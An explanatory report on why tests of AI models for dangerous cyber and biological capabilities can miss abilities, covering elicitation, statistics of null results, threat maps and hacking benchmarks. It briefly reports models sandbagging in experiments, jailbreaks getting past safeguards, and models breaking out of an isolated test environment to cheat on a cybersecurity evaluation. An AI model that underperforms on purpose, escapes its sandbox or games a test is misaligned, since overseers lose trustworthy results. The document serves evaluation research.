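# Testing AI models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities: why the tests can miss what a model can do

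## What a dangerous-capability test measures and how it can miss

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluations in this report test whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, have abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and some governments run their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that began testing in November 2023, had studied more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025.

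A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, which differs from what it tends to do and what its developer allows it to do. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top. Testing whether those safeguards hold is a separate task, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of large AI developers, leaves out of scope. Capability matters even when a model refuses, because a user may find a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past the model's training. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also retrain it to stop refusing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how the institute's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, although the expert effort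 this took varied 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Testers therefore want to know what a determined user could get a model to do despite its refusals. Many use a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, so that they do not mistake a refusal for inability.

Developers test models before release largely because they have promised to act on the results. Several have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical commitment, in which the developer tightens security, controls access and monitors use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Lawmakers have started to build on this practice. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for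 general-purpose AI covers evaluations of the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks.

A false negative is a test result that misses an ability the model has. Under an if-then commitment, it means the promised action is never triggered. *Evaluation Awareness* (2026), from the policy think tank IAPS, explains that the model is released to the public without the safeguards, monitoring or access limits that its real abilities called for. Testing just before release may also be too late. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

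### The main kinds of test

Written questions are the cheapest kind of test. Testers collect them into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare a model's score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same tasks. Specialists with doctorates score 38% on the UK AI Security Institute's private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models passed that score in 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored as much as 60% above it. As scores rise like this, a benchmark becomes less useful, until it reaches saturation, when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

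Testers usually measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks, which a model solves by finding a hidden piece of text, so software can score the result. They can also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can safely attempt a long attack with many steps. In both, the model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act repeatedly in a loop.

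People enter in two ways. In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists question a model freely and look for help that would matter to an attacker. In an uplift study, ordinary participants attempt a task with or without the model, and the researchers compare the groups. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that this comparison should be a core measure of safety, since the harm a model adds is whatever a user can do with it beyond what conventional tools already allow. In one such study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. (The 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, and the study measured the writing, which is some way from doing it.)

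Choosing among these tests requires a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, how they would do it, and where an AI model would help them. If specialists think a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most would-be attackers, a quiz on biology facts tests the wrong thing.

### Success and failure do not weigh the same

Success on a test shows that a model can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the fault may lie in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was good enough. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. Someone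 with a better scaffold may later succeed with the same model. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with partial skill at each step of a dangerous task might fill the gaps from material a user provides, so failure at the separate steps is less reassuring than it looks.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that tests for misuse by people don't need to reveal everything a model could ever do. Testers need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, and they can have advantages, such as a version without refusals or the chance to train the model further on dangerous tasks. These are probably enough against an amateur but may not be against a state with money and specialists, and they mostly disappear once the model's weights leak. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were overlooking important threats or failing to bring out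 enough of what models could do.

A success can also mislead, because it shows only that the model can do the task, which may be much easier than the harm people fear. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, raised this problem when it invited research proposals in early 2025. It said that Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, measured a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and did not directly test whether a model could find the rare, previously unknown flaws that elite attackers use. It saw a similar gap in LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. The foundation wanted tests hard enough that passing them would indicate a serious risk, since most existing tests could at best rule one out. A model that cannot do the easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the hard one, but a failed test supports that inference only if the testers elicited the model's full ability.

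### Where the errors come from

A false negative can arise in at least six ways.

- Nobody tested the task that matters. Coverage is the share of the dangerous tasks in a domain that a set of tests actually samples, and it is never complete. The Frontier Model Forum gives the case of a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats, which specialists had taken to be the bottleneck, and that still helps an attacker with some step nobody evaluated.
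- The prompt or the tools held the model back. Even the format of the answer options can move a score.
- The budget ran out. A token budget is the amount of text, counted in word fragments, that a model may read and write during one attempt. Some tasks simply take more.
- The model refused, and the scorer wrote down a failure.
- The task was faulty. No model earns a point on a question whose answer key is wrong.
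- The model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may be underestimating the most that models can do, especially when an attacker uses them. This is because it often cannot train the models further, does not give them the largest possible computing budget at test time, and does not always experiment with scaffolds made for the task.

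Tests can also produce false positives, where a result credits a model with an ability it lacks or overstates how much that ability would matter outside the test. The model may have seen the questions during training and memorised the answers. In multiple-choice tests it can reach the right option by a shortcut, which inflates scores, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Models can also cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation (CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, 2026). Test conditions can also be easier than those of a real attack. An uplift study gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and the materials, all of which an attacker would have to find.

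Most of these mistakes were visible early. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) is now mainly of historical interest, since the models and many of the benchmarks it discusses are long out of date, but it remains a frank first-hand account of them. The company, which makes Claude, had run a benchmark for social bias on which 1 means strong stereotyping, −1 means strong stereotyping in reverse, and 0 means none. Some models scored 0, which pleased the staff, but those models were not answering the questions. The staff learned this after a colleague who had helped build the benchmark asked whether they were.

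The same post describes trials in which specialists probed models for national security risks. It calls such red teaming "presently more art than science", because each tester probed differently and nobody could compare the results. The post also describes an outside audit by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was checking Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. The auditors kept their methods largely to themselves to protect the integrity of the test, but this also limited how much Anthropic could help them. When Anthropic's staff saw the final report, they realised that they could have helped the auditors find more, because getting a model to perform near its limits is hard research and most of the people who know how to do it work at the AI companies.

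### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose that the test is sound and the model still fails every time. How much does this establish? If the model has a chance p of succeeding at each try, and the tries are independent, then the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a run becomes. Setting the chance of the run equal to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound:

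p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warn that such a trial doesn't show the drug is harmless. For ten tries the bound is about 26%, so a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of one in four.

| Failed tries, no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate gives this result |
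|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The UK AI Security Institute normally gives each model ten tries at each task. Its published scores average over many tasks and so rest on far more data, but on any single task, a model can fail ten times in a row even if its chance of success per try is well above zero. An attacker can keep trying, and one with a 5% chance per try will succeed at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time. This matters most when each try takes little money or effort and the attacker can see at once whether it worked.

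The formula also makes the result look stronger than it is, because it assumes independent tries. Ten tries with the same poor prompt are closer to one test repeated ten times. The bound then applies to that prompt, with that scaffold and budget, but not to a better prompt. Medicine has had the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked.

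Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test provides when no prompt produces harmful output. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that a model produces some harmful output at a certain rate and that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is one in a hundred, 520 prompts without a harmful output favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1, which is respectable evidence. If the higher rate is one in a thousand, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. A clean result that is informative about common failures can therefore reveal very little about rare ones. A more discriminating test needs far fewer attempts. If a procedure would succeed nine times in ten when the model has the ability and one time in ten when it does not, a single failure shifts the odds by a factor of nine against the model having the ability.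 In the one-in-a-thousand case, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without harmful output, to shift the odds as much.

This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, since it shows that a model's failure can be strong evidence. But the tester must know how often the procedure would have succeeded on a model that had the ability, and poor elicitation hides that rate. On the broader question of whether a model could produce some output under any procedure, Kaur agrees with them that a success testers can reproduce is strong evidence, while a null result barely changes the odds.

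*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applied standard tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of absent abilities had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. The paper also proposes checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is sufficient. This can provide the same guarantee with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

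### One model, many uses

These calculations cover only one task. A general-purpose model accepts any text, in many languages, from any user, and works with whatever tools that user connects to it, including tools built after the tests. Testers cannot try every combination. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluations usually look at one model at a time, although an attacker could get ideas from one model and detailed instructions for carrying them out from another. Barnett and Thiergart worry about abilities that nobody would think to test. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological dangers that people have missed.

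Adding more tests improves coverage but also raises the chance that at least one of them wrongly clears the model. If a tester checks 20 separate abilities, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that has the ability, the chance of at least one wrong clearance can reach 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore apply corrections that hold each test to a stricter standard when there are many tests, which requires more trials.

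Whether a finite set of tests can establish a broad ability is partly a mathematical question. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when results on some tasks in a family can guarantee results on all of them. In one of the cases they analyse, the number of samples needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the settings differ from one another. Intuitively, when tasks are similar, results on a few of them are good evidence about the rest. But the tasks a hacker might want a model to do vary widely, and nobody has a complete list of them.

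### Cyber tests and biology tests

Tests can come closer to real attacks in cyber than in biology because hacking happens entirely on computers. Testers can build a copy of the target, let the model attack it, and have software check whether the attack worked. But capture-the-flag tasks cover only a limited part of real attacks, and CSIS notes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks or a real crisis. Still, anyone who doubts a negative result can rerun the test with better tools or a larger budget and see whether the result changes.

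No tester will ever release a pathogen to see whether a model helped produce it. Legal and safety limits also rule out many of the intermediate steps, so every biology test measures a proxy, a safe ability that should go along with the dangerous one. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has models write plans for laboratory procedures and uses other models to grade them from 1 to 10. A grade below 5 means the plan lacks at least one essential component. Its researchers then carried out some of the plans in a real laboratory to check the grades against practical success at those procedures. But making a weapon would also take materials, skill and a good deal of troubleshooting, and how much a model would help with each of those is a separate unknown.

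Medical researchers also rely on proxies, such as a blood test that stands in for survival. Kaur notes that, for these researchers, a proxy supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. They can check this by tracking which patients survive. Almost no such record exists for biological weapons, so testers rely on expert judgement about which proxies matter and how high a score should cause alarm.

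## Deciding what to test: two attempts to map cyberattacks and biological threats

Before experts can judge which proxies matter, someone has to list the dangerous tasks that the proxies stand for. Coverage is the share of tasks on this list that the proxies represent. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published a list for cyberattacks, and researchers at two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, published one for biological weapons made from bacteria.

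A list lets testers measure coverage, but a single number can mislead. Suppose a tester sorts a set of hacking challenges by attack stage and by the skill a human would need. The counts in this example are invented.

| Stage | Beginner | Practitioner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Breaking in | 30 | 36 | 12 |
| Staying hidden | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Using the access | 18 | 0 | 0 |

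The set has 120 challenges for 12 cells, an average of ten per cell, but five cells are empty. A model could score 10% or 90% on the set, and neither score would show whether it could stay hidden from a competent security team. Coverage is 58% if one challenge is enough to cover a cell, and 42% if a cell needs ten. A tester could also weight the cells by how often attackers use them or how much damage they could do, and would get a different number. All of these figures are relative to the grid, so they don't account for any stage that nobody thought to include.

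Even a cell with many tasks may reveal little about a model's ability if the tasks are saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative for this reason. Publishing the number of tasks in each cell at least lets readers find the areas with few tests. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology prompts that tests refusals rather than ability, lists the number of prompts under each theme. One theme has 26 prompts, while others have six.

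### Google DeepMind's attack chains

Security specialists often describe a cyberattack as a chain of stages. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: reconnaissance, preparing the malicious code, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing a foothold, controlling the compromised machine remotely, and carrying out the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use this chain to organise their tests in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that existing evaluations focus heavily on exploitation and too little on reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access once inside.

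The DeepMind team began with records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving attackers from more than 20 countries. It added a public database of major incidents and detailed breach reports from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary. The team then used this material to pick seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working), intercepting communications, two common kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through zero-days, which are flaws the defenders don't yet know about.

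The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages at which cost or lack of skill holds attackers back. They studied Mandiant's timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. But cost is central to their argument, because they think the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make expensive stages cheap. They suggest that testers could track how far AI lowers the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

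The team used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs that were aimed at the bottlenecks. The company had kept them private, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got the syntax of a command wrong, or kept trying small variations on an approach that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That was reasonable in March 2025, but the model is now several generations old and the result has no bearing on current models.

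The breakdown by skill is less dated. Gemini succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Each percentage is based on few tasks, because the 50 challenges were spread over four skills. The team also suspects that the operational security tasks were easier for the model because they needed fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. Still, if the test had included only exploitation challenges, Gemini would have scored about 6%, and the test would not have measured its stronger skills.

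DeepMind's own coverage is uneven too. The paper lists eight techniques under exploitation and only three under installation, although the team considers skill at avoiding detection most relevant to installation and remote control. The framework also calls for metrics such as the time a model saves compared with a human, but the main results are solve rates. The team's chart of possible savings at each stage is an interpretation of those rates, not a direct measurement.

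### A hierarchy of biological tasks

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) criticises large collections of unconnected biology questions because their scores can mislead. Suppose a model fails 75% of the questions, but the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. The model looks weak even though it has supplied what an attacker needs. The paper also argues that most benchmarks ignore the difference between a state programme and a small group of amateurs, and that most leave out the parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as planning and secrecy.

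They use a hierarchy with five levels. A category is a broad area of activity, such as production. Each category contains elements, each element contains tasks, and each task has queries, which are questions an attacker might ask while trying to complete it. A prompt is the exact wording that a tester gives to the model. Testers can therefore trace every prompt back to a task and add up results at any level.

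| Level | Number |
|---|---|
| Categories | 9 |
| Elements | 27 |
| Tasks | 117 |
| Queries | 1,361, cut from 2,991 |
| Prompts | 1,010, cut from more than 7,000 |

Ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft of the categories and elements and then proposed the tasks. Their current or former employers included the White House science office, the FBI and Johns Hopkins University. To write the queries, the researchers recruited seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology, because amateurs and microbiologists would ask different questions. At least three people worked on each task, and five worked on those where the experts thought AI could help a great deal. The researchers then cut more than half of the queries by dropping those that anyone could answer easily without AI, merging duplicates, and setting aside questions about terrorism in general.

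The prompts went through a stricter filter. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, gathered more than 7,000 candidates from web-based prompt writing, red teaming and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and weak prompts and kept only those they considered diagnostic, at most about one in seven of the candidates. A prompt is diagnostic if an ordinary web search does not easily produce a good answer, so a model that answers it well gives the user more than a search easily would.

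In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) piloted the prompts on one unnamed, openly available model and had 15 experts rate the answers. On average the answers were accurate (7.3 out of 10) but incomplete (4.8). About 10% crossed the lower of two alarm thresholds for accuracy, completeness and hazard all at once, and 1% crossed the higher one. The researchers concluded that the risk from the model was relatively low and similar across the nine categories.

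The evidence for similarity is thin in places. The published percentages are consistent with about 18 rated answers in the smallest category, attack enhancement, and 29 in operational security, compared with more than 300 in production, some of which repeat a prompt with a different bacterium. The tasks are spread much more evenly, with 13 of the 117 in operational security and 20 in production. None of the 18 attack enhancement answers crossed the higher threshold on all three scales, but if the answers were independent, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate would still be about 15%. The pilot also reports a looser measure, which flags an answer that is either hazardous or both accurate and complete, but its figures by category cannot be right, because all nine are above 75% while the figure for the whole set is 48%.

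### What a map of past attacks leaves out

In DeepMind's framework, a stage is covered when the model has to carry out a technique that attackers use there, while the biothreat framework counts a task as covered when the model has to answer questions about it in writing. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a competing scheme for classifying risks, criticises the biothreat framework for lacking an explicit scale of escalation, which would show how close an answer brings someone to causing harm.

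Neither map comes from people who have carried out the attacks. DeepMind had the better evidence, because hackers leave traces and Google had thousands of records. But the records cover only the attempts that Google detected, by people using the AI of the time. Attackers don't keep asking for help that a model is too weak to give, so requests that were pointless in 2024 hardly appear, even if a later model could fulfil them. The team tried to look ahead by favouring attack types that AI might make easier, but all seven types in its basket are old ones. It promises to keep updating the basket.

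There are few past biological attacks to learn from. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody involved in their project had ever planned or carried out one, so the experts had to reason from old cases and general principles. The researchers also asked them for tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years, whatever new technology came along. This keeps the benchmark from going out of date quickly, but it also steers the experts away from tasks that exist only because of a new technology, and a new route to a weapon would probably first appear among those tasks.

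*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for models that use tools, recommends basing threat models on both historical attempts and the capabilities that new technology could bring. It also recommends making each task a step in a single pathway to harm, so that testers can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) derives its eight risk categories from existing rules, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU's AI Act. Regulators have already agreed that these risks matter, but treaties and laws are slow to take account of new science. Two computational biologists led the writing of the benchmark's scenarios.

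The biothreat researchers share the ordered list of 117 tasks only with vetted users because it might serve as a blueprint. This is a sensible precaution, but it means most readers can't check whether the list is complete or help find the gaps.

### Should testers concentrate on bottlenecks?

The argument for testing only bottlenecks is that testers have limited time and money, and they learn far more per hour from testing the step most likely to stop an attacker. If an attack has three steps that must all succeed, and an attacker has a 90% chance at each of the first two and a 5% chance at the third, the chance of completing the attack is about 4%. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 4.5%, while a model that lifts the third step to 50% raises it to about 40%.

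This reasoning depends on knowing where the bottleneck is, and a general-purpose model may remove a different one. The same attacker might have a second route, on which the first step is the hard one. Testers who check the model only on the first route's hard step would see it fail and report little risk. But if the model raises the chance of success on the second route's hard step to 50%, the attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding overall. DeepMind's use of seven attack types, each with its own bottlenecks, helps avoid this mistake, but only for routes that attackers already use.

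Bottlenecks also differ between attackers. Ackerman and colleagues note that a small terrorist cell may struggle to obtain and weaponise any agent, while a state that can already do both may struggle with mass production or with designing something new. AI could also increase harm without removing a bottleneck. If it lets a criminal group run a hundred times as many mediocre attacks, they may overwhelm defenders even though no single attack is more sophisticated. DeepMind's team itself thought that in early 2025 AI mainly offered attackers speed and scale.

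So bottlenecks are a good place to start, but the other stages need testing too. A quick test at each one would guard against the worst surprises, and testers could follow up wherever a model did unexpectedly well.

### How companies model threats

Large AI developers now use many of the same methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among its member companies, describes the usual steps. A company sets out the stages of an attack and states its assumptions about the attackers' skills, tools and intentions. It imagines the worst outcomes, often by looking at disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, and writes detailed scenarios. Then it asks at which stages a model would make the biggest difference. The Forum advises companies to revise this work as attackers change their methods, but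 says only that they should "consider" tying each threat to a particular test.

Company thresholds have converged on two dangers, a model that lets people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks and a model that carries out an attack from start to finish without human help. Almost every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign. The wording still varies a good deal. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold referred to a "moderately skilled" attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while one of Meta's described an outcome, the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Several companies refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Forum admits that nobody has settled what those words mean.

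Most companies have concentrated on the beginner's column of the grid. The Forum observes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is an exception, since its most severe level mentions a well-resourced expert. The usual justification for focusing on beginners is that skilled groups gain less from a model because they can already do so much. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the biological risks, accept this but add that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a group already has specialists, laboratories and data. They want testers to report uplift separately for each kind of user.

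One row also looks incomplete. The Forum recommends checking whether a model can do five things much better than existing resources can: plan an attack, find a zero-day, write complex malware, extend its access inside a system, and attack a well-defended target on its own. It doesn't list avoiding detection separately, even though DeepMind found that skill neglected and Gemini did best at it. An attack on a well-defended target might test that skill, but the Forum acknowledges that cyber ranges often have no defenders to hide from.

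Companies don't share a common set of tests either. The Forum lists nine public cyber benchmarks that its members cite, and for seven of them it names only one company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite SWE-bench Verified, but it measures how well a model fixes bugs in ordinary software. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but says the right combination remains unclear.

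### Biological design models

Both maps assume a language model that reads and writes text. Biologists also use AI models trained on proteins or DNA, which predict what a mutation will do or generate new sequences. Evo 2, one of the most capable, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Scientists have used it and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues stress that no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed by experiment that it works, and that Evo 2's viable designs closely resemble known sequences.

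A tester has to check whether such a model predicts a dangerous property correctly and whether its designs work. A written quiz cannot measure this, so the tester has to score sequences instead of answers. The test also needs its own list of dangerous tasks. Chan and colleagues set out a scale that runs from predicting a protein's structure, through designing a working protein or gene, to building a viable organism with hazardous properties. They warn against treating success at a low level as if it were success at the highest.

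There are many models to test. One survey counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one openly available component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. Anyone can train an open model further, so testing only the released version is not enough. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later trained it on some of those viruses and restored a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

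Some developers have noticed the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 plans separate tests for models trained on biological and chemical data, and acknowledges that there is less earlier research to build on. The biothreat researchers leave design models and automated laboratories for later work.

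Design models and language models may matter most in combination. Design models usually take expertise to operate, which keeps many people from misusing them, but a language model could remove that obstacle by running the software for the user. RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether seven leading language-model agents could choose a suitable biological tool for a given task, and found that such assessments were still scarce.

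## How prompts and tools change the score: InterCode-CTF and CyberSecEval 2

After choosing their tasks, testers must decide what the prompt says, which tools the model gets, and how many times it may try. Two hacking benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, InterCode-CTF and CyberSecEval 2, show how much these decisions can change a score. In both cases a large company published low scores, and other researchers soon reached much higher ones with better prompts and scaffolds. Current models find such tests easy, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still useful because some of them hold the model fixed.

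### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. The model types commands into a simulated computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. *InterCode* (2023), the paper on the underlying framework, notes that people and AI agents can rarely solve such a challenge in a single attempt.

In the first published test, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, or 29%. This was consistent with *Gemini* (2023), which reported that Google's best models could solve some entry-level challenges but struggled when a task needed longer exploration and planning. In September 2024 EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools built for hacking, solved 72 of 100. Three months later Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies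 dangerous AI abilities, reported 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

These four scores don't form a single trend, because the tasks and models differed. The Palisade team dropped 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on web pages the agent could not reach. EnIGMA could have scored as high as 85% on the remaining 85 tasks. Palisade's best agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the work and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to draw up a plan.

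The team also ran several models in the benchmark's original scaffold, so readers can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

| Scaffold | Main model | Planning | Tries per task | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | none | 1 | 26 |
| Original | GPT-4o | none | 10 | 43 |
| Original | o1-preview | none | 1 | 49 |
| Palisade's | GPT-4o | none | 5 | 78 |
| Palisade's | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
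| Palisade's | GPT-4o | o1-preview | 5 | 81 |
| Palisade's | GPT-4o-mini | o1-preview | 5 | 71 |

The original scaffold allowed ten actions per task. The model could see only its last five steps, and only 500 characters of each output. Palisade's version kept the full history, allowed 30 turns, had more software installed, and used a feature that kept GPT-4o's commands in a valid format. It also used a prompting method called ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning before each action.

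In the original scaffold, with one try per task, GPT-4o solved about the same share of tasks as Gemini 1.0 had in DeepMind's test. With ten tries, it solved 43 tasks. In Palisade's scaffold, it solved 79 with five tries, and using a stronger model, o1-preview, as the planner added only two more. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scaffold and prompts, but this doesn't show that Gemini 1.0 would have gained as much from them.

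The team also ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the system at a time to see how much it contributed. The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the old way of reading the model's commands, and four fewer with 10 turns instead of 30. Removing the extra software, removing the planning step and shortening the time limit on commands each lowered the total by three. These losses add up to 21 tasks, far fewer than the 36 that separate the two scaffolds when GPT-4o is the only model used. This is probably because the parts compensate for one another. An agent with fewer turns can still succeed if each turn is more productive, and allowing five tries keeps many of the remaining failures from lowering the score. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

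Turtayev and colleagues worried that the models had seen the answers in training, because an agent using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Without those nine tasks, the best agent still solved at least 72 of the remaining 76. This check would miss a model that had memorised how to solve a task but not its flag. But GPT-4o had the same training in both scaffolds, so memorisation alone is a poor explanation for how much better it did in the new one.

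### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

The second case is cleaner because the model and the tasks both stayed the same. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests that Meta released in April 2024. Some measure whether a model can exploit a flaw in a short program. The model reads the code, supplies an input meant to trigger the flaw, and receives a score between 0 and 1. Software generates most of the programs at random so that a model can't have memorised the answers.

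No model did well. GPT-4 Turbo got the best score on the buffer overflow tests, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, with just 0.05. The best score on advanced memory corruption, a harder category, was 0.24. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models of the time weren't likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) objected to how Meta had posed the tasks. They belonged to Project Zero, a Google team that searches for security flaws. In Meta's test, the model saw the whole program and had to reply with only the answer, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Human specialists, by contrast, find flaws by testing one idea after another. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Project Naptime, which let models write out their reasoning and gave them a code browser, a scripting tool, a debugger, and a way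 to submit answers for automatic checking. Each try could last up to 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo's scores changed as follows.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

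Extra tries alone raised the buffer overflow score only from 0.02 to 0.20, and every success was a partial solution worth half a point. Adding reasoning and tools raised the score to 0.71 in a single try. With ten tries as well, the score was perfect, 20 times the figure Meta had published.

On the memory corruption test, Meta had published a score of 0.16 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand got the same score when they repeated it. Then they added a more sensitive crash detector, and the score doubled to 0.32 with no change to the model or the prompt. Compared with that figure, Naptime's tools barely helped in a single try. They helped much more over 20 tries, perhaps because the tries differed more from one another.

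Glazunov and Brand also noticed that many of the generated programs had an unintended, much easier solution. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Part of the gain was therefore a false positive, which they found only by reading through the results.

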